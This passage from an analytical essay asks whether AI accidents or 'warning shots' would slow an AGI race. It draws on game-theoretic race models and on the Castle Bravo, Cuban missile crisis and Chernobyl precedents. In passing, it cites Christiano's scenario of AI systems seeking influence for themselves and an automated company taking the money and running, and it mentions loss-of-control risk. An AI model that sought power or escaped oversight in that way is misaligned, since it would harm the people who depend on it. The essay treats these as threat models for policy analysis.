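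Full knowledge is not always the most dangerous case, although Armstrong and colleagues write of "the curse of too much information". If enmity (e) is 0.5 and skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own skill and 67 per cent when they know everyone's. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it.

The paper does not examine an event that changes beliefs about the disaster itself, but the effect can be calculated from its scale. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100. The difference between winning and losing is then half the difference between winning and disaster, so e is 0.5. If a warning shot convinces both teams that a disaster would be −300, e falls to 0.25. A leader that is 0.2 ahead then raises its care from 0.4 to 0.8. In this model, evidence of danger slows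 teams down because each team can choose to be more careful and has more reason to.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Its model has two states, and luck affects which one wins. Luck matters less when the race is more "decisive", meaning that a small lead improves the chance of winning by more. A state that is 0.5 ahead after allowing for its precautions has a 62 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a more than 99 per cent chance if it is 10.

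When the model includes luck, making capabilities public has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so public capabilities make a race less dangerous than if each state knew only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one than when researchers have to search widely for something that works. If AI progress comes mainly from known methods and more computing power, the AI race may be one of the exceptions.

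Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as one of their examples. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay the work for more calculations and tests. They say the government chose not to wait partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein, who had pressed for an American bomb, later wrote that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

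Sputnik fits this model less well. In this model, a state that learns it is far behind should compete less, but the United States spent more when it feared it was falling far behind. This is probably because the missile race didn't end when one country got there first. The country that came second still had good reason to build missiles, and could build as many as it wanted.

### A catastrophe that falls on everyone

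In the May 2026 draft *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan makes the most direct argument that warning shots will not slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tan argues that a danger, however large, will not make rivals hold back if it falls equally on the state that deploys the technology and the state that waits, though many people expect that a large enough danger eventually would.

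The model has two states. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and p the chance that deployment is safe. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize. A state that deploys first can expect:

pV − (1 − p)D − I

If its rival deploys first, the state gets no prize and saves the cost of deploying, but it still suffers if there is a catastrophe. It can expect:

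−(1 − p)D

The term (1 − p)D appears in both lines, so it makes no difference to the choice between them. Deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I. Tan calls the point where the two payoffs are equal the preemption threshold:

V = I/p

A state with no rival would use a different test. It would deploy only if it expected to gain something overall, which requires a larger prize:

V = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

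Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and p is 0.5. The preemption threshold is then 20, and the threshold for a positive expected gain is 120. If the prize is worth 60, a state that deploys first can expect −30, while a state that lets its rival deploy can expect −50. Both states therefore want to deploy first, even though each expects a loss from doing so.

Doubling D to 200 leaves the preemption threshold at 20 and raises the other one to 220. A state that deploys for a prize of 60 can now expect −80, and a state that waits can expect −100. The advantage of going first is still 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It was 100 wide when D was 100, and is 200 wide when D is 200. (The draft subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when it measures this range, but the conclusion is right.)

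Tan's states have less control over safety than the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. In Tan's model, p rises with the time spent on safety research, but when a state decides what to do, it takes p as given and can only deploy or wait. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the teams in the earlier model more careful but doesn't change what Tan's states do. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between. They can delay a release or add safeguards, but nobody knows how to achieve a chosen level of safety for a system as powerful as AGI.

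Tan applies the result to warning shots such as a trading program setting off a market crash, or a program balancing a power grid by cutting electricity to hospitals. Such an event may raise a state's estimate of D, but D does not appear in the preemption threshold. Tan writes in the abstract that warning shots will fail to deter the race, but says in the discussion only that a decisive effect is unlikely unless the event changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to impose penalties or share the prize.

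This argument is incomplete because an accident is evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, as well as how bad it would be, and that likelihood affects the preemption threshold through p. If a warning shot lowered p from 0.5 to 0.25 for both states, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40. So a warning can delay deployment even in Tan's model, though the rise in the threshold may be too small. With a prize of 60, both states would still want to go first.

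### Whose accident it was

So far both states have had the same chance of deploying safely. Tan also considers a state that thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. That state has an extra reason to go first, because it believes that doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their own company as a safer or better developer than its competitors.

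If p_self is the state's estimate of its own chance of deploying safely, and p_rival its estimate for the rival, the preemption threshold is:

V = (I − D(p_self − p_rival))/p_self

In this version D does matter, but in an unexpected way, because a state deploys sooner the more it fears a catastrophe. With I at 10, D at 100, p_self at 0.5 and p_rival at 0.45, the threshold is 10. Doubling D lowers it to 0, so the state would deploy even a system with no value to it, just to stop its rival from deploying one. Tan concludes from this that a warning shot could speed up the race.

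Tan applies this to changes in D and does not consider who had the accident. Under the same formula, who had the accident can matter just as much. The figures in the table follow from the formula but do not appear in the paper.

| What the state learns | D | p_self | p_rival | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10 |
| A catastrophe would be twice as bad | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
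| The rival has an accident | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The state itself has an accident | 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 22.2 |
| The state itself has a worse accident | 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 37.5 |
| An accident lowers both estimates | 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 11.1 |

An accident in a rival's laboratory makes a state more eager to go first, while an accident in its own makes it less eager. So if each of two states believes it is slightly safer than the other, an accident in one slows that state down and gives its rival a reason to hurry.

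This depends on what the rival concludes about its own systems. If its engineers decide they could have had the same accident, both estimates fall together and the threshold hardly moves. If they blame the other country's carelessness, an explanation governments will often find more comfortable, only p_rival falls.

A state that believes it is the less safe of the two becomes more cautious as the danger grows, as most people would expect. With p_self at 0.40 and p_rival at 0.45, doubling D raises its threshold from 37.5 to 50. It would rather let the safer rival go first. But few governments or companies in a race seem likely to believe they are less safe than their rival.

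### Would the rival really go ahead?

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy AGI even if the state waits. Waiting therefore leaves the state facing the full risk of catastrophe. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, a state that did not strike first could expect peace to continue because its rival feared retaliation, so waiting was worth about 0. With the same numbers as before, the threshold for striking first would be 120 instead of 20, and a more destructive war would raise it further.

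Tan treats these as two separate situations, but there are many cases between them. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if a state waits, and suppose that neither state loses anything if both wait. With equal safety on both sides, Tan's formula then becomes:

V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D)/p

If the rival is certain to deploy, q is 1 and the threshold is 20, as before. If q is 0.9, the threshold is 30, and if q is 0.5, it is 70. Doubling D raises the last two thresholds to 40 and 120. This extension is not in Tan's paper, and it ignores the chance that a state that waits will win the prize later. But it shows that the size of the catastrophe affects the threshold unless a state is certain that its rival will deploy.

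Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by letting both sides choose. They begin from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1 unit, and a country that has them when its rival does not can take 2 units from the rival. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, but if both build, each has spent 1 unit and gained nothing.

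In the RAND model, two countries choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A, and the other gets B. If only one of them accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Neither country gains by breaking away from mutual restraint if:

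(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is the expected advantage from accelerating while the other country holds back. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, this advantage is 16. With c at 10, a country gets 60 if both hold back and 66 if it accelerates alone, so it accelerates. If a warning shot convinces both countries that c is 30, a country gets only 46 by accelerating alone, so it will hold back if it expects its rival to hold back.

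But a race between them is stable too. With c at 30, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating as well and 14 by holding back. The rival's acceleration imposes c either way, so c doesn't affect the choice. Tan found the same cancellation. In both models, then, a state races if it is sure its rival will, but the models differ on whether it has to be sure before it races.

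We can also use the payoffs in the RAND model to calculate how much a country must trust its rival before it should hold back, although the report does not do so. In the example, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than 16/c. This threshold is 53 per cent when c is 30 and 27 per cent when c is 60. Evidence of greater danger therefore reduces the trust needed, but a country that is certain its rival will not hold back should not hold back either, however great the danger.

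Tan responds that the RAND report describes the period before a race begins, when both sides can still choose to cooperate. In Tan's model, the race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. This response only partly works, because Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts for many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In one version, if either country breaks the agreement, both accelerate permanently. This threat can keep both at the slower pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both earn more in the meantime from steady development than they would if both rushed.

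The simplest version of the longer race also shows how a warning could undo restraint. Suppose that c is still 10 and that a country earns 1 more per round from steady development than from accelerating alone. Restraint is stable if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is 10 per cent, but not if an event persuades both countries that the chance is 20 per cent. Evidence that the technology is dangerous helps restraint by raising c, while evidence that it is close weakens restraint because the first-mover's prize becomes more urgent. A striking demonstration of what an AI system can do might easily provide both kinds of evidence.

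Abraham and colleagues also mention that hasty development might cause minor accidents, and that public anger might then slow down the country that rushed. If this raised x from 0.3 to 0.4 in the example, the advantage from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8, and restraint would be stable even with c at 10.

It is hard to say which assumption better describes the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that treats Chinese deployment as certain is overestimating q, and could bring about the race it fears. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that a state confident of winning may prefer a race to an agreement that limits or shares the gains. It replies that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, so every state should prefer joint restraint when the winner is uncertain.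 Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The RAND model seems to better fit a period when several developers are still improving their systems and governments can watch one another. Tan's seems closer to the last few weeks before a deployment that both sides believe will decide the race. Neither paper offers evidence about how much trust governments have. Tan points out that the AI race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, but this would also have happened if governments had not believed the experts.

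### Penalties, shared prizes and inspection

A warning shot might still slow a race by leading people to change the payoffs, even if it cannot do so by frightening them. Tan proposes two ways to change them. One is private liability, under which a developer would deposit a large sum before deploying a system and lose it if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. Only the state that deploys pays this penalty, so it does not cancel out. In the example with I at 10, D at 100 and p at 0.5, a penalty of 200 would raise the preemption threshold from 20 to 220. Tan calculates that 220 is also the right threshold for the two states together, since a catastrophe would do them 200 in combined harm.

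Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller penalties would still help. A penalty of 20, for example, would raise the threshold from 20 to 40. Collecting the money is a harder problem, because a national regulator could impose such a penalty on a company, but no authority could impose one on the United States or China.

The other proposal is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, which is an agreement made in advance to redistribute the profits from AGI. If the loser receives a share S of the prize, the preemption threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)p). A share of 20 per cent would raise the threshold from 20 to about 33, and 45 per cent would raise it to 200. With equal shares, neither state would have a reason to go first.

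Some sharing might happen without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, in which case the winner would not take everything and the pressure to go first would be weaker. A formal promise to share is less certain, because if the winner gained dominance over its rival, as Tan assumes, the rival could not make it keep the promise.

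Verification means checking what a rival is doing, for example by monitoring its computing hardware or sending independent auditors. Abraham and colleagues consider it essential because a country will hold back only if it can see that the other is holding back too. Tan agrees that it would help in the early stages. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away from deploying AGI, the leader no longer has to fear that the rival will win the prize while it waits. It can then use the threshold of 120 and spend the time on safety.

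Towards the end of a race, the same information could be dangerous. A state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan calls this "breakout" instability, and recommends combining verification with prize-sharing so that the trailing state has less to lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that the danger depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the trailing state is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

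Verification would therefore help most if it began while the states were still far from deployment and had time to agree on what would happen if one of them pulled ahead. If inspectors accurately reported that a rival was only weeks from finishing, the news would still be an alarming shock, like Sputnik.

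## The case that shocks restrain: Castle Bravo, Cuba and Chernobyl

In August 1963, nine months after nearly going to war over Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that they had argued about for years. People who expect warning shots to slow a race have this kind of sequence in mind. A frightening event shows both rivals that they share a danger, and each can see that the other has noticed it too. Frightened voters press their leaders, who reconsider proposals they had refused. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable when the shared danger is large enough and each side expects the other to hold back. A scare that has visibly affected both sides is one of the few things that could create this expectation quickly.

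### Who hopes for a warning shot

In his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, imagined a world that had come to depend on AI systems, some of which were seeking influence for themselves. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company, for example, might take the money and run. Many people would understand the general danger, but it would be hard to measure and expensive to reduce, so they might not respond "until we have a clear warning shot".

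Christiano was stating a condition here, and did not promise that a warning shot would produce a response. In the same sentence, he added that a society good at stopping small failures may never experience a medium-sized one. Elsewhere in the post, he expected any state that "put on the brakes" to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily.

He sounded more hopeful in an interview that year, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019). He thought the evidence for danger was still too weak to justify confident pessimism, so people who were not worried in 2019 might well worry later. Rohin Shah adds in his newsletter summary that Christiano saw some use even in discovering that nobody could make advanced AI safe. Nobody wants to build a system that works against them, so this knowledge would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build one.

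On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why small failures might teach people too little. Developers could fix each one with a simple change, such as judging an AI system's work over a month instead of a week. This would solve every problem they had seen so far, and any remaining problem would be larger or more elaborate than anything in their experience. He also thought a lot depended on whether the people raising the alarm could propose a remedy. If they could only tell others to be scared and perhaps stop, everyone would reply that somebody else would go ahead and do it worse.

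The blunter hope for an "AI Chernobyl" comes largely from one unnamed person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV that the chief executive of an AI company had told him the outlook was so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, infers from the same remark that the industry's leaders have accepted that a catastrophe is needed, but one private comment reported second-hand is weak evidence for that. Russell himself wants governments to act without a disaster. He told Gilman that an AI Chernobyl might be a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid, or froze a country's banks for weeks, and killed people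 who depend on hospitals and deliveries of medicine.

Others use the comparison as a warning. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports such a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. In Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge says a disaster could do to AI what the *Hindenburg* fire did to airships. He and the unnamed executive both expect a disaster to hold the technology back, though Wooldridge fears that effect and the executive hopes for it. The nuclear cases partly support their expectation.

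### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test's planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The usual explanation is that the designers expected one form of lithium in the fuel not to contribute, but it added greatly to the explosion. In 2014 the American government still kept the full explanation secret.

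The fireball touched the reef, and debris fell as radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles, by the Nuclear Museum's estimate. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of their own personnel, but the people of Rongelap and Utirik had to wait two days. A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was fishing 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger zone. Later research put the exposure of its 23 crew at 290 roentgens, when the limit for American test staff was 3.9. The US government tried to control information about the test, but failed once the boat reached port on 14 March. One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse.

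American officials did not respond with restraint. The Navy enlarged the danger zone to 570,000 square miles, ten times its former size. The embassy in Tokyo asked the Japanese government whether the fishermen had Communist relatives. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, then alarmed the public by telling reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. The other five tests in the series went ahead, the last on 14 May.

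Others called for a halt. On 20 April the Marshall Islanders' representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests in their islands, or at least to make them safer. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on all nuclear testing. But two months after the most destructive accident in the history of American testing, the American military's view of the race had not changed. On 30 April the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and that Moscow could catch up by breaking the agreement.

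Testing increased over the next four years. Between 1954 and 1958, the annual number of tests rose from 6 to 77 in the United States and from 10 to 34 in the Soviet Union. Opposition also grew. More than 30 million Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union included a test halt in its disarmament proposals. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. He lost the election, and the halt did not begin until 1958, four years and eight months after Bravo.

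Part of the delay came from a lack of preparation. In 1952 a few American advisers, including Vannevar Bush, had suggested that the United States postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement with Moscow that neither side would hold one, but the government went ahead. So in 1954 diplomats had no draft treaty ready and no agreed method of detecting violations. Bravo gave many people a reason to want a ban, but governments still had to work out what to ban and how to verify it.

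### Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and six days later he announced a naval blockade. The most dangerous day was 27 October. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Meanwhile, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

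The crisis led to the hotline in less than eight months. The two leaders had bargained by letter, and Khrushchev's long message of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later he had his answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. American diplomats had already proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, but as one item in a broad plan for general disarmament that had little chance of success. After the crisis they proposed it separately. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in April 1963, and the two sides signed the agreement on 20 June. It set up a pair of teleprinter links and did not require either side to give up any weapons.

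The Partial Test Ban Treaty took a little longer and had a longer history. Negotiators had failed to agree on a ban on all tests because the United States wanted inspectors to check suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders saw as spying. In April 1959, Eisenhower had suggested getting around this by banning tests in the atmosphere first. Britain and the United States presented a full draft of a partial ban on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis. Khrushchev turned down both offers.

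The test ban came up again in the letters that ended the crisis. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests, and offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven, and by spring the talks had stalled again. In June Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere unless others did. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. Each side could detect explosions above ground from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Negotiators finished the text in eleven days, and foreign ministers signed it on 5 August 1963.

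Khrushchev therefore refused a partial ban in August 1962 and accepted one eleven months later. The crisis is the most obvious explanation, and two other changes may have contributed. Both countries had just finished their largest series of tests, 96 American and 79 Soviet in 1962 alone, some of them during the crisis itself, so they had less to lose by stopping tests above ground. Khrushchev was also breaking with China, so he had less reason to worry about its objections to a deal with Washington.

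Although the Cuban crisis seems to have made the leaders more willing to settle, Bravo largely determined what they agreed to. The treaty's preamble lists among its aims ending the contamination of "man's environment by radioactive substances", a concern that did not come from the crisis. The campaign against fallout had kept the subject on the diplomatic agenda for nine years, and without it there would probably have been no draft for Khrushchev to accept.

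### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine during a safety test. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. About thirty workers and firefighters died within a few months. A study for several United Nations agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it.

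Governments reached their first agreements quickly. On 5 May the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international warning system in a television address. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to tell others promptly about a nuclear accident that could send radiation across their borders. The second sets out how countries can request and provide help.

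The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, partly because of Three Mile Island. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to make them binding. The contrast with Bravo fits Christiano's point about remedies. Campaigners in 1954 could say what they wanted but not how to verify it, whereas the diplomats of 1986 were asking for little and already had most of the text.

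The request was also easy to grant, because warning the neighbours about an accident does not put a country behind in any race. Neither convention sets a safety standard for reactors. Governments adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994, and it left each country to regulate its own plants.

Soviet engineers made more substantial changes to the reactors themselves. In the Chernobyl design, known as the RBMK, the nuclear reaction could speed up as the cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections that could briefly raise the power as the rods entered the core, so an emergency shutdown could make a runaway reaction worse. Engineers had noticed the control rod problem at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the designers had promised to correct it but did not.

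After the explosion, engineers redesigned the rods, added more neutron-absorbing material to the cores, raised the enrichment of the fuel from 2 to 2.4 per cent, and cut the time for an emergency shutdown from 18 seconds to 12. Of these examples, this is the clearest case of a shock forcing through changes that officials already knew they needed. But the Soviet Union kept using the design. The three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl were running again by the end of 1987, and the last of them closed in 2000.

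The case for a wider effect rests on Chernobyl's influence on Gorbachev. He later wrote that the accident changed his view of nuclear war, and that one heavy Soviet missile could hold a hundred Chernobyls. If the Soviet state could barely cope with an accident at one reactor, it had little hope of coping with a nuclear attack. In December 1987, some twenty months after the accident, he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty reduced the stock of weapons, which neither the hotline nor the test ban had done.

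Most of what Gorbachev proposed after Chernobyl, however, had already been proposed before the accident. He had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in January 1986 he had called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. The United States had proposed the central idea of the INF Treaty, that both sides should give up this class of missile altogether, in 1981. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to want a smaller arms budget. He did extend the test halt in his May 1986 address, but the United States carried on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

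Chernobyl may have made a bigger difference to inspection. In September 1986, at a Stockholm conference that had begun in 1984, the Soviet Union for the first time accepted an agreement that let foreign inspectors check its military exercises and gave it no right to refuse them. The INF Treaty later included much stricter inspections. The accident had embarrassed officials who defended secrecy, which probably helped Gorbachev overrule them. He was already moving towards greater openness, and Chernobyl seems to have strengthened and perhaps hurried that policy, but the evidence does not show that the accident caused the INF Treaty.

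### Did the race slow down, or one practice within it?

The 1963 treaty did not stop nuclear testing. The table uses the usual published counts, excluding the two bombs dropped on Japan and 24 joint US-British tests.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 to the last test | 683 | 494 |

The two countries carried out two-thirds of all their tests after the treaty year. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet average rose from about 10 to about 16. The later tests took place underground, where they produced far less fallout and public anger.

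The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept the weapons laboratories strong, ran a large programme of underground tests and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that this partial halt to testing would slow Soviet progress and so prolong the American lead. The Joint Chiefs had used that lead in 1954 as a reason to refuse a halt. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

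The Soviet Union also expanded its missile force after the Cuban crisis, from a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time to about 1,500 ten years later. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, is said to have told an American negotiator soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. On this reading, Soviet leaders concluded that they had backed down because they had too few missiles.

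The Cuban crisis does not account for the whole increase. The Soviet government had approved the R-36, a heavy missile that became an important part of its force, in April 1962. But it approved the UR-100, the lighter missile it deployed in the largest numbers, in March 1963, five months after the crisis. By then the United States was also building hundreds of Minutemen, which would have given Moscow a reason to build more even without the crisis. The crisis probably added to a build-up that was coming in some form. In 1963 both governments were therefore preparing larger forces while making it easier to avoid an accidental war.

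These shocks mainly restrained particular dangerous practices, while the race continued. Supporters of the restraint view can reply that this is what restraint usually means. States rarely agree to stop competing, but they do agree not to compete in certain places or by certain methods, as they did in Antarctica in 1959 and again in 1967, when they banned nuclear weapons from orbit. By that standard the test ban did a great deal. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the end of 1962, so it had to change how it tested. Neither it nor the United States tested above ground again. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the average radiation dose from fallout around the world peaked in 1963 and then fell steeply.

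The treaty also limited the weapons to some extent. In 1961 the Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb in the air. No one could safely test anything close to that size underground, where the largest explosions reached about 5 megatons. Both sides could still build big bombs from existing designs, but they could no longer test new large designs at full power.

This reply is convincing within limits. A rule that stops people from spreading radioactive ash across the world is worth having even if it removes no missiles. The rule also meets the definition of restraint, since it restricted development more than either side had planned before 1962. But it does not support the larger hope, which Russell's unnamed executive seems to hold, that a disaster would bring the race itself under control. An AI accident might lead to a similar rule, such as one requiring developers to test a system's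 hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection. That could prevent a repeat of the accident while leaving companies free to build more capable systems as fast as before.

A narrow rule can even make a broader one harder to get. Fear of fallout had driven the test-ban movement, and most of the public lost interest once the explosions went underground. Kennedy and Khrushchev had described the treaty as a first step towards ending all tests. Governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

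## The case that warnings change little, or become a reason for more of the technology

The test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo and allowed most testing to continue. Nate Soares expects even less from a warning shot about AI. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he treats COVID-19 as a practice run that governments failed.

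In early 2021 Soares urged people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risk. He treated a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly to study it, as the test. Only a few researchers do this work, often with public money, and no large industry depends on it. He argued that if governments could not agree to ban it just after a pandemic had killed tens of millions, they would not agree to restrain AI, where the profits are enormous and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. By late 2022 he thought the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

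Soares has some sympathy for the objection that the campaigners were young and unknown and would carry more weight in twenty years. But he says anyone who relies on this has to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

MIRI's other argument is that a shock mostly helps people who already know what they want. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Iraq, whose government some American officials wanted to overthrow before September 11. The attacks gave those officials an excuse, though Iraq had little to do with what happened. The companion describes this as a reason for some hope, since politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

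Without such politicians, AI companies might explain the disaster to suit themselves. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a bioweapon, a company could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that it had to hurry to build a better system for fighting pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, the company could say that a more intelligent system would have recognized the trick.

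Even an AI company that wanted to learn from an accident might not be able to. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers cannot trace a model's strange behaviour to a faulty part. According to the companion, they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

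People may also disagree about whether they have seen a warning at all. The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, anyone who prefers to can call the event a small bug. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point from personal experience. Its author had spent years working out what various AI abilities would mean for society, so the release of ChatGPT came as a clear warning. Someone who had not done that thinking could have seen only a clever chatbot.

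### Eight conditions for a useful warning

A 2026 framework that starts from MIRI's view of superintelligence lists the conditions an event would have to meet to produce effective limits on AI. The event has to be likely enough to be worth waiting for, and timely, meaning it comes while prevention is still possible.

A warning also has to be visceral. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House intervened. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated and cut power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it.

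The event has to be sudden, because people get used to gradual change. Police drones that drop tear gas caused local outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting response. The event also has to be unexpected, so that observers see something their beliefs had ruled out. This conflicts with the first condition, since the most likely disasters tend to be the kind people have already seen.

People must then attribute the harm to AI, whether or not AI caused it. There must be a backlash against further development rather than demand for more. Finally, there must be a worked-out policy and people in a position to push for it, as there were for reporting nuclear accidents after Chernobyl.

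The framework applies the other seven conditions to five kinds of event.

| Event | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; may leave governments too busy to act in time; increases demand for medical AI |
| AI in military command | Already in use | Secret and gradual; armed forces see mostly benefits |
| Armed robots used against people | Visceral; the early steps have already happened | Gradual; people may blame the police or the manufacturer; robots can spare soldiers |
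| Much better drone software | Could come early and make a striking demonstration | May look like ordinary progress; armed forces will want it |
| AI-driven cyberattack on vital services | Likely and visceral; AI's part is fairly easy to detect | Familiar; increases demand for AI in defence |

According to the framework, there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Any list of conditions this long will tend to make such a response look unlikely. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of eight independent conditions, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. But the framework's conditions are not independent, because a severe enough disaster would probably be visceral, sudden and unexpected. The standard for an adequate response is also very high. A rule as useful as the 1963 test ban would count as a failure if companies could keep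 building more powerful systems.

### Why harm can increase demand

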